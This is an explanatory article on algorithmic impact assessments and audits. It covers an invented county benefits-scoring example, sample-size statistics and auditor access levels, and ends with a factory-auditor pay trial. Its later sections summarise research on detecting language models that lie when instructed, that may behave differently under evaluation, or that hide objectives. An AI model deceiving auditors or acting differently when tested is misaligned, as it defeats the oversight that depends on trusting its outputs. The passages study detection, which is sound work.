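# Published algorithmic impact assessments and third-party audits: what they show about an organization's AI systems

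## What impact assessments and outside audits involve

Government agencies and companies use automated decision systems, software that scores, ranks or sorts people, to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a welfare payment or a visit from a social worker. These people can rarely see how the software works, but two kinds of document offer them some help. An *algorithmic impact assessment* is a structured account of whom a system may affect, how badly, and the planned response. The organization that builds or uses the system usually writes it. An *audit* examines a system, or the organization behind it, against stated criteria and ends in a finding. Most readers see only a *public summary* of either document, the part that the organization publishes.

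US federal agencies have had to write environmental impact statements for major projects since 1970. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), written for the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, proposed extending this practice to automated decisions. It cited a 2017 article by the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who had suggested something similar for predictive policing.

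Under the plan from Reisman and colleagues, a public agency that wanted to buy a system would first publish its own definition of an automated decision system, disclose the systems it had or wanted, assess each one for inaccuracy, bias and harm, and explain how outside researchers could examine it once it was running. The public could comment, and people who thought the assessment inadequate could complain to an oversight body or go to court. The agency would repeat the process on a schedule, such as every two years. Reisman and colleagues contrasted this with data protection impact assessments under European law, which organizations need not share with the public and which give outside researchers no role. Much of the plan's force came from research access and the right to challenge an assessment, and both are missing when an organization borrows the name but keeps only the self-assessment.

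### An impact assessment, step by step

In an invented example, a county pays food and cash benefits to poor households and gets 40,000 applications a year. It wants to buy a model that gives each application a fraud-risk score from 0 to 100. Applications that score above 70 will go to an investigator, and those households will wait about five weeks for money that others get within days. The county is the *deployer*, the organization that uses the system on people, and the vendor is the organization that built it.

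The county's assessor starts by describing the system's purpose and deciding what counts as part of the system. Reisman and colleagues wanted a definition that leaves out tools like a spell-checker but includes the people around the software, since officials shape what goes into a model and interpret what comes out. So the county should describe the score, the cut-off of 70, the investigators' queue and the letter that tells a family to wait. "Reducing fraud" is too vague as a purpose. In its April 2025 rules for federal agencies' use of AI, the White House budget office (OMB) tells agencies to back the expected benefit with specific metrics or qualitative analysis, to compare it with the existing process, and to describe the data behind the model and its fitness for the job.

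The next step is to identify the people affected. They include applicants, their children, who depend on the same payment, and the caseworkers who take the angry calls. Some eligible families may also never apply because they have heard about the investigations, and a county that consults only its own staff will probably miss them. *Assembling Accountability*, a 2021 report by Emanuel Moss and colleagues published by the research institute Data & Society, describes several problems with public consultation. Taking part is work, vulnerable people may be harmed by it, and an agency can hold a consultation out of obligation and change nothing.

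Then the assessor rates the harms, typically by how likely and severe each one is and whether it can be reversed. Data & Society distinguishes harms, which people experience, from impacts, which are measurable proxies for harms that institutions can act on. In a hiring tool, the impact might be different error rates for men and women, and the harm is unfair exclusion from the job. In the county, the impact might be the share of valid applications that the model sends to an investigator, and the harm is five weeks without grocery money. The proxy can fail to reflect the harm. In 2018, Facebook commissioned a human rights assessment of its role in the violence in Myanmar, which over half a million Rohingya had fled. The consultants never used the word "refugee" and instead described effects on abstract rights such as security and privacy.

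As remedies, the county could raise the cut-off to 85, pay families while the investigation runs, or give them a quick appeal. It could also decide not to buy the model. Data & Society observe that this option tends to be hard to argue for, because the assessor has to weigh projected harms against projected benefits and can only guess how things would go without the project.

OMB then requires an independent review, after which an accountable official must sign to accept the risk of a "high-impact" use. A use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, on the ground that meeting it would raise overall risk or obstruct critical operations, and the agency must publish a summary of each waiver with its justification.

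The amount of detail published varies. Reisman and colleagues asked for both an evaluation detailed enough for outside experts to scrutinize and a non-technical summary for everyone else. An *algorithm register*, such as those Amsterdam and Helsinki launched in 2020, is a public list of automated systems with only a few lines on each.

The last step is review. Reviews at fixed intervals are easy to enforce, but the county's vendor may retrain the model every month, so a sensible rule would also require a review when the system changes. OMB asks for periodic updates throughout a system's life.

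### What can differ between assessments

Two organizations can follow these same steps and produce documents that differ greatly in value. Data & Society compared five established kinds of assessment (fiscal, environmental, human rights, data protection and privacy) and found the same ten components in all of them. Here are two ways the invented county could arrange each component.

| Component | A weak arrangement | A stronger one |
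|---|---|---|
| Source of legitimacy | The county's own voluntary policy | A state law that sets the contents |
| Actor and forum (who explains, who judges) | The benefits office reports to its own director | The office answers to a regulator that can halt the system |
| Catalyzing event (what triggers the assessment) | The office decides case by case | Every purchase of a scoring system |
| Time frame | Once, after launch | Before purchase and after each retraining |
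| Public access | One page on a website | The full text, with marked redactions |
| Public consultation | A comment form, in English, for a week | Paid sessions with applicants, in their own languages |
| Method | A yes/no questionnaire for the project manager | Tests on past applications, plus interviews |
| Assessors | The team that wants the model | Outsiders whose fee comes from a pooled fund |
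| Impacts | Overall accuracy | Wrongly delayed payments, by language and office |
| Harms and redress | A general complaints address | A fast appeal, with back payment |

Data & Society puts most weight on the actor and the forum. It uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. A voluntary assessment or audit does not meet this definition, because the organization explains its conduct only to itself. Data & Society grants that voluntary work still has effects.

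Their environmental example suggests why the forum matters. When a petroleum company wanted to drill dozens of gas wells on federal land in Wyoming, it hired its own consultants to write the impact statement. The consultants had an apparent conflict of interest, but the Bureau of Land Management reviewed their statement, opened it to public comment and decided whether to issue the permit. The county's assessor could be as honest as those consultants and still be writing for nobody with the power to refuse approval.

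Data & Society derived its components by comparing laws, histories and sample documents. It did not measure which arrangements reduce harm, so "stronger" in the right-hand column is based on argument.

### How an audit runs

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2018), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence" and evaluating how far the auditee meets the criteria. ISO wrote the guidelines for management systems, meaning an organization's policies and procedures, but allows other uses if the auditor has the right competence. The sequence of gathering evidence and then evaluating it against criteria also works reasonably well for software.

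Suppose the county bought the model, a local newspaper reported on delayed payments, and the county then hired an audit firm. The *engagement contract* comes first and sets the fee, the deadline, who owns the report and who may publish it.

The contract also sets the *scope*, meaning the systems, uses, groups, harms and period the auditor will examine. The county's audit covers applications from 2025, for language groups that make up at least a tenth of the total.

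*Audit criteria* are the standard the auditor judges against. They can come from a law, a standards body or the audited organization itself. Data & Society note that the criteria may be only the developer's own technical description. The county picks an *impact ratio* of at least 0.80 as its criterion. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate, here the share cleared for fast payment, divided by the rate of the most selected group. The bias audits required by New York City's hiring law use the same measure.

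How much assessments and audits can prove depends on where their criteria come from. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of four British regulators, argued in its 2022 discussion paper *Auditing algorithms* that an audit without commonly agreed standards can provide advice but not assurance.

*Access* is what the auditor may see or use, which may be limited to outputs or include internal model data, documents, logs and staff. The county hands over scores and case files and lets the firm interview investigators, but the vendor refuses to share the model or its training data. OMB tells agencies in the same position to query the system and observe its outputs, or to give the vendor test data and collect the results. These methods partly make up for the missing access.

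The tests come next. The auditor works out clearance rates from the records, and would get these numbers if every group were in scope:

| Language of application | Applications | Cleared for fast payment | Impact ratio | In scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30,000 | 92% | 1.00 | Yes |
| Spanish | 8,000 | 80% | 0.87 | Yes |
| All others | 2,000 | 69% | 0.75 | No |

The *finding* is therefore that the system meets the criterion. The auditor never saw the model, so it issues a *disclaimer of opinion* on whether the model uses home address as a stand-in for ethnicity, meaning that it reaches no conclusion.

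The county then reads a draft, corrects factual errors and writes a response saying what it will change. Auditors ordinarily allow this as a courtesy, but it also gives the county a chance to press for softer wording. The final report may go only to management, or to business partners, a regulator or the public. ISO adds a follow-up stage after that, which is easy to skip. People the DRCF consulted complained that audits sometimes lead to too little action, particularly where those affected have no means of redress.

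### Who audits, and the trouble with "third-party"

The county's audit is a *commissioned audit*, in which the audited organization chooses and pays an outside auditor. In an *internal audit*, the organization's own staff do the work. In an *uncommissioned audit*, the work is done by outsiders who have no contract with the organization, such as researchers or journalists.

Each kind of auditor works under constraints. Internal auditors can often see the most, but they answer to the people they are auditing. Commissioned auditors see what the contract allows, work within limits set by the client, and often cannot publish proprietary details. Uncommissioned auditors choose their own questions but usually see only a system's outputs. The news organization ProPublica, for instance, analysed COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, using historical records from Broward County, Florida. Data &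 Society recount that companies have responded to this kind of scrutiny by citing design details that no outsider could have known. Companies can also cut off access. The DRCF cite New York University researchers who studied political disinformation on Facebook, faced legal threats in 2020 and lost their accounts in 2021.

Writers disagree about which of these audits to call "third-party". Data & Society reserves the term for audits by outsiders who see only a system's outputs, and calls a hired auditor with access to the system's inner workings "second-party". *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks*, a joint statement by AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, classes an audit as second-party if the auditor is under contract to the audited company. By that definition, the audits that the largest online platforms must buy under the EU's Digital Services Act are second-party,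 although the law calls them independent. The DRCF, by contrast, uses "third-party" to describe the market of outside firms for hire.

ISO uses the same numbers differently again. Its second party is a customer, or someone else with an interest in the organization, and its third party is an independent body such as a certifier or a government agency. A draft revision, ISO (2025), keeps customer-type audits under "second party". The numbering seems to follow the roles in a sale, with the supplier first, the customer second and anyone outside the deal third, so a certifier is a third party even if the supplier pays it. Critics of algorithm audits care about that payment, so they number audits by who pays and what access the auditor has. ISO also counts work done "on behalf of" an organization as first-party. The county's audit firm could therefore be a first, second or third party, depending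 on whose definitions are used and whether it issues a certificate. The terms "commissioned" and "uncommissioned" avoid this ambiguity.

The dispute over the term matters because "third-party" suggests independence. AlgorithmWatch worries about audit capture, in which auditors cater to clients to keep lucrative contracts, and about *audit-washing*, the use of a weak or narrow audit to give false assurance about a system. Critics have described several audits that companies publicised as audit-washing.

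### Three questions an auditor can answer

An auditor might ask whether the right paperwork exists, whether people followed the process it describes, or whether the system behaves acceptably, and the answers can differ completely.

The county has a written rule that an investigator must open every delayed file within ten days. An auditor who checks only for the document will pass the county. If the audit firm also pulls 200 delayed files and finds that investigators opened 130 of them on time, it will know that the process failed in about a third of those cases. Neither check tests whether the model picked the right families to delay.

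The DRCF uses a similar division. Its governance audit looks at policies, documentation and oversight, so it can cover both paperwork and process. The other two types examine a system's behaviour. An empirical audit measures the system's effects from its inputs and outputs, while a technical audit examines the data, code and methods. An empirical audit can show that Spanish-speaking applicants wait more often, but generally not why, or how to fix it. A technical audit may find the reason, but it costs much more. Neither can be exhaustive, since nobody can test every possible input.

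Most readers care most about whether a system behaves acceptably, which depends heavily on what counts as acceptable. Data & Society describe a *specification dilemma*, in which a system can do harm both when it fails to work as specified and when it works perfectly. The county's model might be very good at spotting mismatched addresses and still harm families whose addresses don't match because they have moved three times in a year.

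Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a screening tool to help staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. According to Data & Society, the tool went through internal audits, an outside fairness audit that the county sought, a commissioned ethics review and a critical study by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks. The results diverged widely and often conflicted. Data & Society blames the lack of any forum with the authority to reconcile them. A simpler reason for some of the disagreement is that the reviewers asked different questions. Eubanks had no set benchmark, and Data & Society concedes that most people would not call her work an audit. Readers learn very little from hearing that a system passed an audit unless they also know what question the auditors asked and what criteria they used.

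### What drops out on the way to the public

The county now publishes a factually correct summary: an independent audit found that the screening tool meets the 0.80 fairness standard for all groups examined.

Much had been left out of the audit before the auditor began writing the report. The scope excluded the 2,000 applicants who used other languages, whose ratio of 0.75 would have failed. The auditor also could not examine the model itself because the vendor refused. The audit covered 2025, so if the vendor retrained the model in March 2026, families in June would face a version that nobody had audited. The DRCF warns that after retraining, earlier performance figures are not guaranteed to hold and new biases may have appeared.

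The summary also omits the full report's disclaimer about home addresses and the 70 files that investigators opened late. Suppose the full report also recorded that the model delayed 4,000 applications within scope and that investigators found a real problem in 600 of them. Then 3,400 households waited five weeks needlessly. No criterion covered that number, so it didn't affect the finding, and the summary omits it.

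Organizations give four main reasons for holding material back, and each has something to it.

Vendors use trade secrecy to keep competitors from copying their models. Reisman and colleagues accept that parts of a system have commercial value, but doubt that its existence, its purpose or the results of an agency's assessment do. They want agencies to make vendors waive trade secrecy over testing and validation before a contract is signed, while the agency still has leverage.

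If the county reveals that the cut-off is 70 and that a mismatched address adds 30 points, fraudsters will adjust. The DRCF call this "gaming" and suggest that sometimes only auditors or regulators should see the details.

A table that breaks results down by language and town could compromise privacy, because one cell might cover only six people and their neighbours could identify them.

A page showing that the county knew about a ratio of 0.75 would help the lawyer of a family suing the county. Keeping the page private may not protect the county. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2019 would have let companies decide whether to publish their assessments, but Data & Society points out that litigants could still have obtained them in court. That access gives the public some indirect protection, though it plausibly also gives assessors a reason to write less down.

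Publishing everything would not solve the problem on its own, since lay readers can struggle to follow a long technical document. For platform audits, AlgorithmWatch makes the narrower request that redactions be overseen more closely, to check that each is proportionate to the risk of disclosure, and that vetted researchers get access to unredacted reports. For the invented county, readers may need even less. It could publish the scope, the dates, the disclaimer and the 3,400 needless delays without exposing the vendor's code, helping a fraudster or identifying an applicant, so liability is the only one of the four reasons that counts against publishing them.

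## What an auditor can detect with limited access

The county's audit firm had scores and case files from 2025 but never saw the model. A firm in that position examines a finite number of cases, so its measurements are partly due to chance. It also sees only part of the system, so some faults don't appear in its evidence. Collecting more cases reduces the effect of chance but often doesn't reveal those faults.

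### How many people it takes to measure a gap

Suppose a system selects 50% of one group and 40% of another, which gives an impact ratio of exactly 0.80, the county's pass mark. The auditor doesn't know these rates and has to estimate them from a random sample of each group. The *margin of error* is the distance from the truth that the estimated gap will stay within in 95% of such samples. University of Virginia Library's *Understanding Precision-Based Sample Size Calculations* gives the formula for two groups of equal size:

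$$\epsilon = z\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two selection rates, $n$ is the number of people sampled in each group, $\epsilon$ is the margin of error, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Solving for $n$ gives the sample an auditor needs:

$$n = \frac{z^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{\epsilon^2}$$

With rates of 0.5 and 0.4, the bracket comes to 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49. The auditor needs 1.96² × 0.49 / 0.05², or about 753 people per group, to get within 5 percentage points, and about 4,706 to get within 2. The margin is squared, so halving it takes four times as many people. An auditor who can't estimate the rates can plan for the worst case, where both are 0.5, and would need 769 people per group for the 5-point margin or 4,802 for the 2-point margin.

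Even 753 people per group is often too few to determine whether a system passes or fails. If the sample had selection rates of exactly 50% and 40%, the 95% interval for the impact ratio would be about 0.71 to 0.90. Systems with true ratios of 0.75 and 0.85 could easily produce the same result.

Estimates are less precise for small groups. Suppose 60 people in the county applied in Vietnamese and the model cleared 69% of them for fast payment. As an estimate of how often the model would clear Vietnamese speakers in general, that figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, and reviewing more English-language files would not reduce it.

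Detecting that a gap exists takes fewer people than measuring it precisely. For true rates of 40% and 30%, the University of Virginia Library calculates that 477 people per group give a 90% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, while measuring the gap within 5 points takes 692 per group. It also simulates a sample of 100 people per group from the same true rates, which produced observed rates of 39% and 31% and a confidence interval for the gap from −5 to +21 points. An auditor with that sample would report no significant difference, even though the true rates differ. A public summary that reports no significant difference therefore means little unless it also gives the sample size.

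### What a clean test result allows

Some audits count failures, such as a valid application that the model wrongly delays. Suppose the auditor tests 300 random cases and finds none. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of a clean run is $(1-p)^{300}$. The usual 95% limit is the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run one time in twenty:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

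If 300 trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. The county handles 40,000 applications a year, so that rate would mean about 400 failures a year. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take roughly 30,000 trials without a failure. The 3/n shortcut for calculating this limit, where n is the number of trials, works only at 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on early medical trials, recommends a more flexible expression for other levels. At 99% confidence, the same 300 trials allow a failure rate of up to about 1.5%.

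In medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "no serious adverse effects" result to ask how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. The same questions apply to algorithm audits. If the county's reviewers recognise only half of the wrongful delays they look at, the limit doubles to 2%. If they follow each application for only a week, they will miss a family that runs out of money in the fourth week.

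### Non-random samples and updated systems

Both calculations assume that the auditor sampled at random from the cases it wants to describe. The margin of error accounts only for chance differences between the sample and that larger group.

Suppose the county hands over 80% of its Spanish-language files and can't find the rest, and the model cleared 80% of the applications in the files it handed over. The true rate could be anywhere from 64%, if the model cleared none of the missing applications, to 84%, if it cleared all of them. More files of the kind the county can find will not narrow that range. *Missing data as data* uses burglaries to show that zero reports from 99% of a population are much better evidence of no burglaries than zero reports from 10%, and even then only if people report truthfully.

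Cases can also be too similar to count as independent. If one office processed 300 applications on one morning under one temporary instruction, they provide far less evidence than 300 independent trials would. An auditor that looks for faults by testing the strangest applications it can think of can't estimate the failure rate from those tests. One failure proves that the fault exists. Finding none is mildly reassuring, but the 3/n limit doesn't apply.

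An update raises a similar problem, because the sample describes only the version the auditor tested. If the vendor retrains the model every month and the auditor spreads 300 trials evenly over a year, each version gets 25. Zero failures in 25 trials are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 11%. The auditor can pool the trials only by assuming that the versions behave alike, which is in doubt. An easier check is to run the same random applications through the old and new versions and count how many outcomes change, but someone must have kept the old version.

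### Who has to prove what

When an auditor has too little evidence, the audit's conclusion depends heavily on the auditor's starting presumption. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor abandons that presumption only if the evidence against it is strong enough.

With 100 applicants per group and selection rates of 50% and 38%, the ratio is 0.76. That looks like a fail, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.55 to 1.04, so an auditor can't reject either compliance or non-compliance. The system therefore passes if the auditor presumes compliance and fails if the auditor presumes non-compliance. The county gains by handing over as little as possible when the auditor presumes compliance, but a presumption of non-compliance gives it a reason to hand over more.

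Cen and Alur find that the rules for New York City's hiring law call for enough data for a statistically significant audit but don't specify whether the auditor should presume that the system complies. A statistical test can reject a presumption but can't confirm it, so if the auditor presumes compliance and the system does comply, no amount of data will produce a statistically significant pass. The rules also prohibit auditors from guessing the race or sex of applicants who didn't state it.

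Repeating an audit makes a false alarm more likely. If an auditor runs a fresh test every month with a 5% false-alarm rate, a fully compliant system has about a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year. If the auditor instead reuses the same test data each time, the test's basic guarantees no longer hold.

### Levels of access

An auditor's findings depend on the number of cases and on which parts of the system the auditor can see. The labels in brackets below come from software testing, except the last, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) introduced.

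| Access | What the county's auditor would get | What the auditor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Records only | Past applications and outcomes | Clearance rates for past applicants |
| Outputs on request ("black-box") | The outcome for any application the auditor makes up | Whether changing only the address changes the outcome |
| Scores ("grey-box") | The number behind each outcome | How close a family came to the cut-off |
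| Internal activations and weights ("white-box" if complete) | The model's intermediate calculations, and the ability to retrain a copy | Whether the model internally sorts families by language |
| Documents ("outside-the-box") | Training data, code, internal test results, deployment details | Where a fault came from and whether anyone knew |

An auditor that has only past records can't tell whether a family's address, language or income affected the model's output, because all three vary together in those records. If the auditor can submit its own applications, it can change one detail at a time and see whether the output changes.

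Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should at least be able to request a system's outputs. Training data alone can't show how a system behaves, they reason, because the same data can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness. A description of the training procedure or a diagram of the model without its learned values is also insufficient, because people will interact only with the finished model. Output access also reveals few trade secrets, works before launch, and lets the auditor reuse the same test when the vendor changes the model's design.

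Auditors may need more than a system's outputs, which reveal little about what its developers intended or whether they were careful. Courts may consider both. For example, around 2017, one of the objectives used for Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists later found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had read the training procedure could have questioned the weighting long before then.

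### The 2024 case against output-only audits

When Casper and colleagues first published their paper in January 2024, the known outside audits of leading AI systems had relied on the systems' outputs and limited documents, such as short model descriptions. Industry lobbyists wanted auditors' access to stay limited. In 2021, Google told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code.

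Casper and colleagues objected to output-only audits for several reasons. Auditors can't test every input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and they miss rare failures. Outputs don't show whether good behaviour comes from the model itself or from a filter added afterwards. A system can also pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased.

Internal access could help an auditor check whether a chatbot tells conservative and liberal users what they each want to hear. An auditor who sees only outputs can try many conversations and find no pandering, but the chatbot might still pander in conversations the auditor didn't try. An auditor with access to activations can train a simple classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's internal state. If the classifier can't do it, the model probably isn't tracking the user's politics at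 all, and the classifier's failure is stronger evidence against pandering than any number of clean conversations. Documents can show an auditor which biases to look for, for example by revealing that an unrepresentative group of people produced the training data.

Developers object that deeper access could leak valuable models. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could work on the developer's premises, or submit tests through an interface that runs them without releasing the model, under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. Some AI developers now let outside evaluators work inside the company on agreed terms.

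Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should disclose the access they had, and that deeper access allows substantially more scrutiny but doesn't guarantee a rigorous audit. The first conclusion seems hard to dispute. The second rests on a survey of techniques, most of them for finding failures in neural networks. They did not measure how much better an audit gets with each level of access, or whether more queries would have worked as well.

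### Measuring what access adds

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what an auditor can detect with limited access in three simulated audit tasks. In place of a human auditor, they used a *probe*, a small neural network trained to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could access, how many queries or transcripts it got, and how large it was, and ran each combination 64 times with different random starting points. Each level of access included the ones below it, so a probe given the model's internal activations also got its outputs.

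In the first task the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, rewarding some for treating the groups differently and penalising others for it, so that the gaps varied widely. They trained the probe on 1,155 of these classifiers and held out 253 for the final test. The probe used between 4 and 100 queries per classifier, half from each group.

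They scored the probe by *mean absolute error*, the average difference between its estimate and the true gap. If the true gap is 10 percentage points and the probe estimates 13, the error is 3 points. For medium and large probes, more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 points. A larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries, though some of the smallest probes had layers only one or two neurons wide and were certain to do badly. Access to more of the classifier's internals cut it by only 1 to 3 points.

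A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so an auditor who has the outputs already has the right kind of evidence and mostly needs a larger sample. For the most common type of bias audit, which compares selection rates, the case for internal access therefore looks weak. The case is stronger if the auditor wants to know why the rates differ.

### Answers that don't represent the system

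The second task dealt with honesty, since an audited party could give an auditor answers that don't match what its system does in use. A model might also behave differently when tested, even if no one at the company intends it to. Goyal and colleagues cite research suggesting that language models often detect when they are being evaluated.

The researchers trained 1,500 more small classifiers and gave the probe queries paired with reported responses. Half the responses were genuine, and half were false, meaning they were not the model's real response to that query. The probe had to tell them apart, and its performance was measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing, and 1.0 is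 perfect.

With only the yes-or-no output, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. A bare "yes" doesn't show which input produced it, so an auditor could spot a wrong one only by already knowing what the model would have said, which is what the query was meant to find out. Averaged over all data amounts and probe sizes, the raw score behind the answer added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. The total was only about 0.69, partly because the average includes probes that had a single query per model and barely beat chance. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference.

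This result is in tension with a 2024 claim by Cen and Alur that the results of output-only audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice, although they listed protection against manipulation as a problem for future work. (Cen is an author of both papers.) The guarantee holds only if the auditor queries the same system that the public uses and gets unaltered answers. The county's auditor can't check this with output access alone, but it could partly check it by comparing test answers with live decisions that it had pulled from the payment records itself.

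### Detecting lies, and new kinds of lies

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four full-sized language models with public weights: Mistral (24 billion parameters), Gemma (27 billion), Llama (70 billion) and Qwen (72 billion). They took about 5,000 transcripts per model from the existing Liars' Bench collection. In each transcript, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, for example that Bishkek is a city, and a hidden instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and answered incorrectly about a statement it normally got right. The researchers gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instruction.

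These are the average AUROC scores over the four models, for the largest probe:

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A probe given one hidden layer and 100 transcripts scored slightly higher than one given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Adding deeper layers helped very little, and using 25 times as many parameters in the probe improved the score by at most 0.035. These results are averages, and scores differed between models. With 3,000 transcripts and only the reply text, the probe scored 0.93 on Gemma but 0.80 on Mistral, so a regulator who based an access requirement on Gemma could set it too low for Mistral.

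Goyal and colleagues then tested the trained probes on three kinds of lies that were not in the training data. In the first, a user states a harmful purpose and the model falsely denies knowing something. In the second, the user again states a harmful purpose, and the model picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In the third, the model describes its character as the opposite of what it usually claims. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The multiple-choice lies were the hardest to detect, and on Llama the probe scored 0.49, no better than guessing. It did best on Qwen's false denials of knowledge, at 0.87.

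More training transcripts lowered these scores slightly on average, by about 0.02 or 0.03 when the probe could see hidden layers, though they raised them in some pairings of model and lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probe had partly learned to recognise the instruction to deceive, which the other kinds of lies may lack. Internal access still helped. In all eight pairings for which they report both figures, full access gave higher scores than the reply text alone, by about 0.13 on average. An auditor who had tested its lie detector only on familiar kinds of lies would have reported a score of 0.99 without knowing that the detector did worse on other kinds.

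When lies are rare, most of the replies a detector flags can be honest, even if its true score is 0.99. Such a detector might catch 95% of lies and wrongly flag 5% of honest replies. If 100 of 10,000 replies are lies, it would flag 95 lies and 495 honest replies.

Together, the results of the three tasks support part of the 2024 argument. Internal access made a large difference in detecting altered answers and lies, but hardly any in measuring a gap in outcomes. Goyal and colleagues sensibly conclude that rules should set access, data and computing power together for each purpose, and that an auditor who can't get one may sometimes negotiate for more of another. For detecting lies, extra transcripts didn't on average make up for a lack of access to hidden layers, though on Mistral they could.

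### From simulated audits to deployed systems

The classifiers in the first two tasks are tiny, with five numerical inputs and 865 parameters each, and their data come from clean mathematical distributions. A real benefits model might take hundreds of inputs, some of them wrong or blank. Nobody has shown that the hidden layers of such a model would be as informative as those of the small classifiers, or as uninformative about fairness gaps.

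The simulated auditor also had an advantage over real ones, because its probe was trained on over a thousand similar classifiers for which Goyal and colleagues already knew the right answer. The county's auditor has only one model and doesn't know the right answer for it. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They describe their method as a tool for researchers in controlled settings and say the trends it finds might inform rules for real audits. They also note that their scores are a lower bound, since a better method might score higher with the same access. A small gain from access in the first task could therefore partly reflect the limits of the probe.

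The language models are of realistic size, but they date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind the strongest systems of late 2026. Most of the evidence also concerns lies that the models were instructed to tell. The fall to 0.67 suggests that such a detector might do worse on uninstructed lies, but it doesn't show how well one would do on a deployed chatbot, where the auditor may not know what kinds of lies to expect or how common they are.

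The simulations also left out documents, training data, logs and staff interviews, so they don't test the part of the 2024 argument about access outside the model. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective and a team limited to queries did not. This suggests that broader access helps, but the successful team had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which one mattered. Some failures also occur outside the model. A check of case records would reveal the 70 files that the county's investigators opened late, but even full access to the model's internal activations would not.

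## Experiments on auditor pay and on readers of summaries

An auditor with enough cases and good access may still write a misleading report, particularly if the audited organization chose and pays the auditor. The clearest experimental evidence on how much this arrangement matters comes from pollution audits of factories.

### A trial with factory auditors

Since 1996, the most polluting kinds of factory in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. Each factory hires and pays an audit firm, which visits three times a year to measure pollutants in the factory's smoke and wastewater. The written rules look fairly strict. Auditors must renew their certification every two years, can't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certification for filing inaccurate reports.

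*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the audit system produced unreliable information. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Properly auditing a textile factory, by far the most common kind in the area, cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

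The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. The trial covered every factory in two regions that was eligible for audits by private firms, 473 in all. They randomly assigned 233 of the factories to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
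| Who paid | The factory | A central pool |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | None that affected the auditor | A random fifth of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | No | In the second year |

Staff from independent engineering colleges did the re-checks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds of a re-check but not which readings the colleges would pick. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the rest earned 40,000 or 35,000. Near the end of the trial, the colleges also re-checked a sample of factories still under the old system without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reports with independent measurements in both groups.

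Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for particulates, the fine solids and droplets in chimney smoke. Re-checks found that 59% of factories exceeded it. Auditors reported 73% of their readings in a band just below the limit, compared with 19% in the re-checks. They rarely reported very low readings, which might have attracted attention and would have taken real measurements to document.

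Across all pollutants, the share of readings that met the standard was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the re-checks. The new system cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued under the new system, with auditors putting 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these same firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at factories in the new system. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

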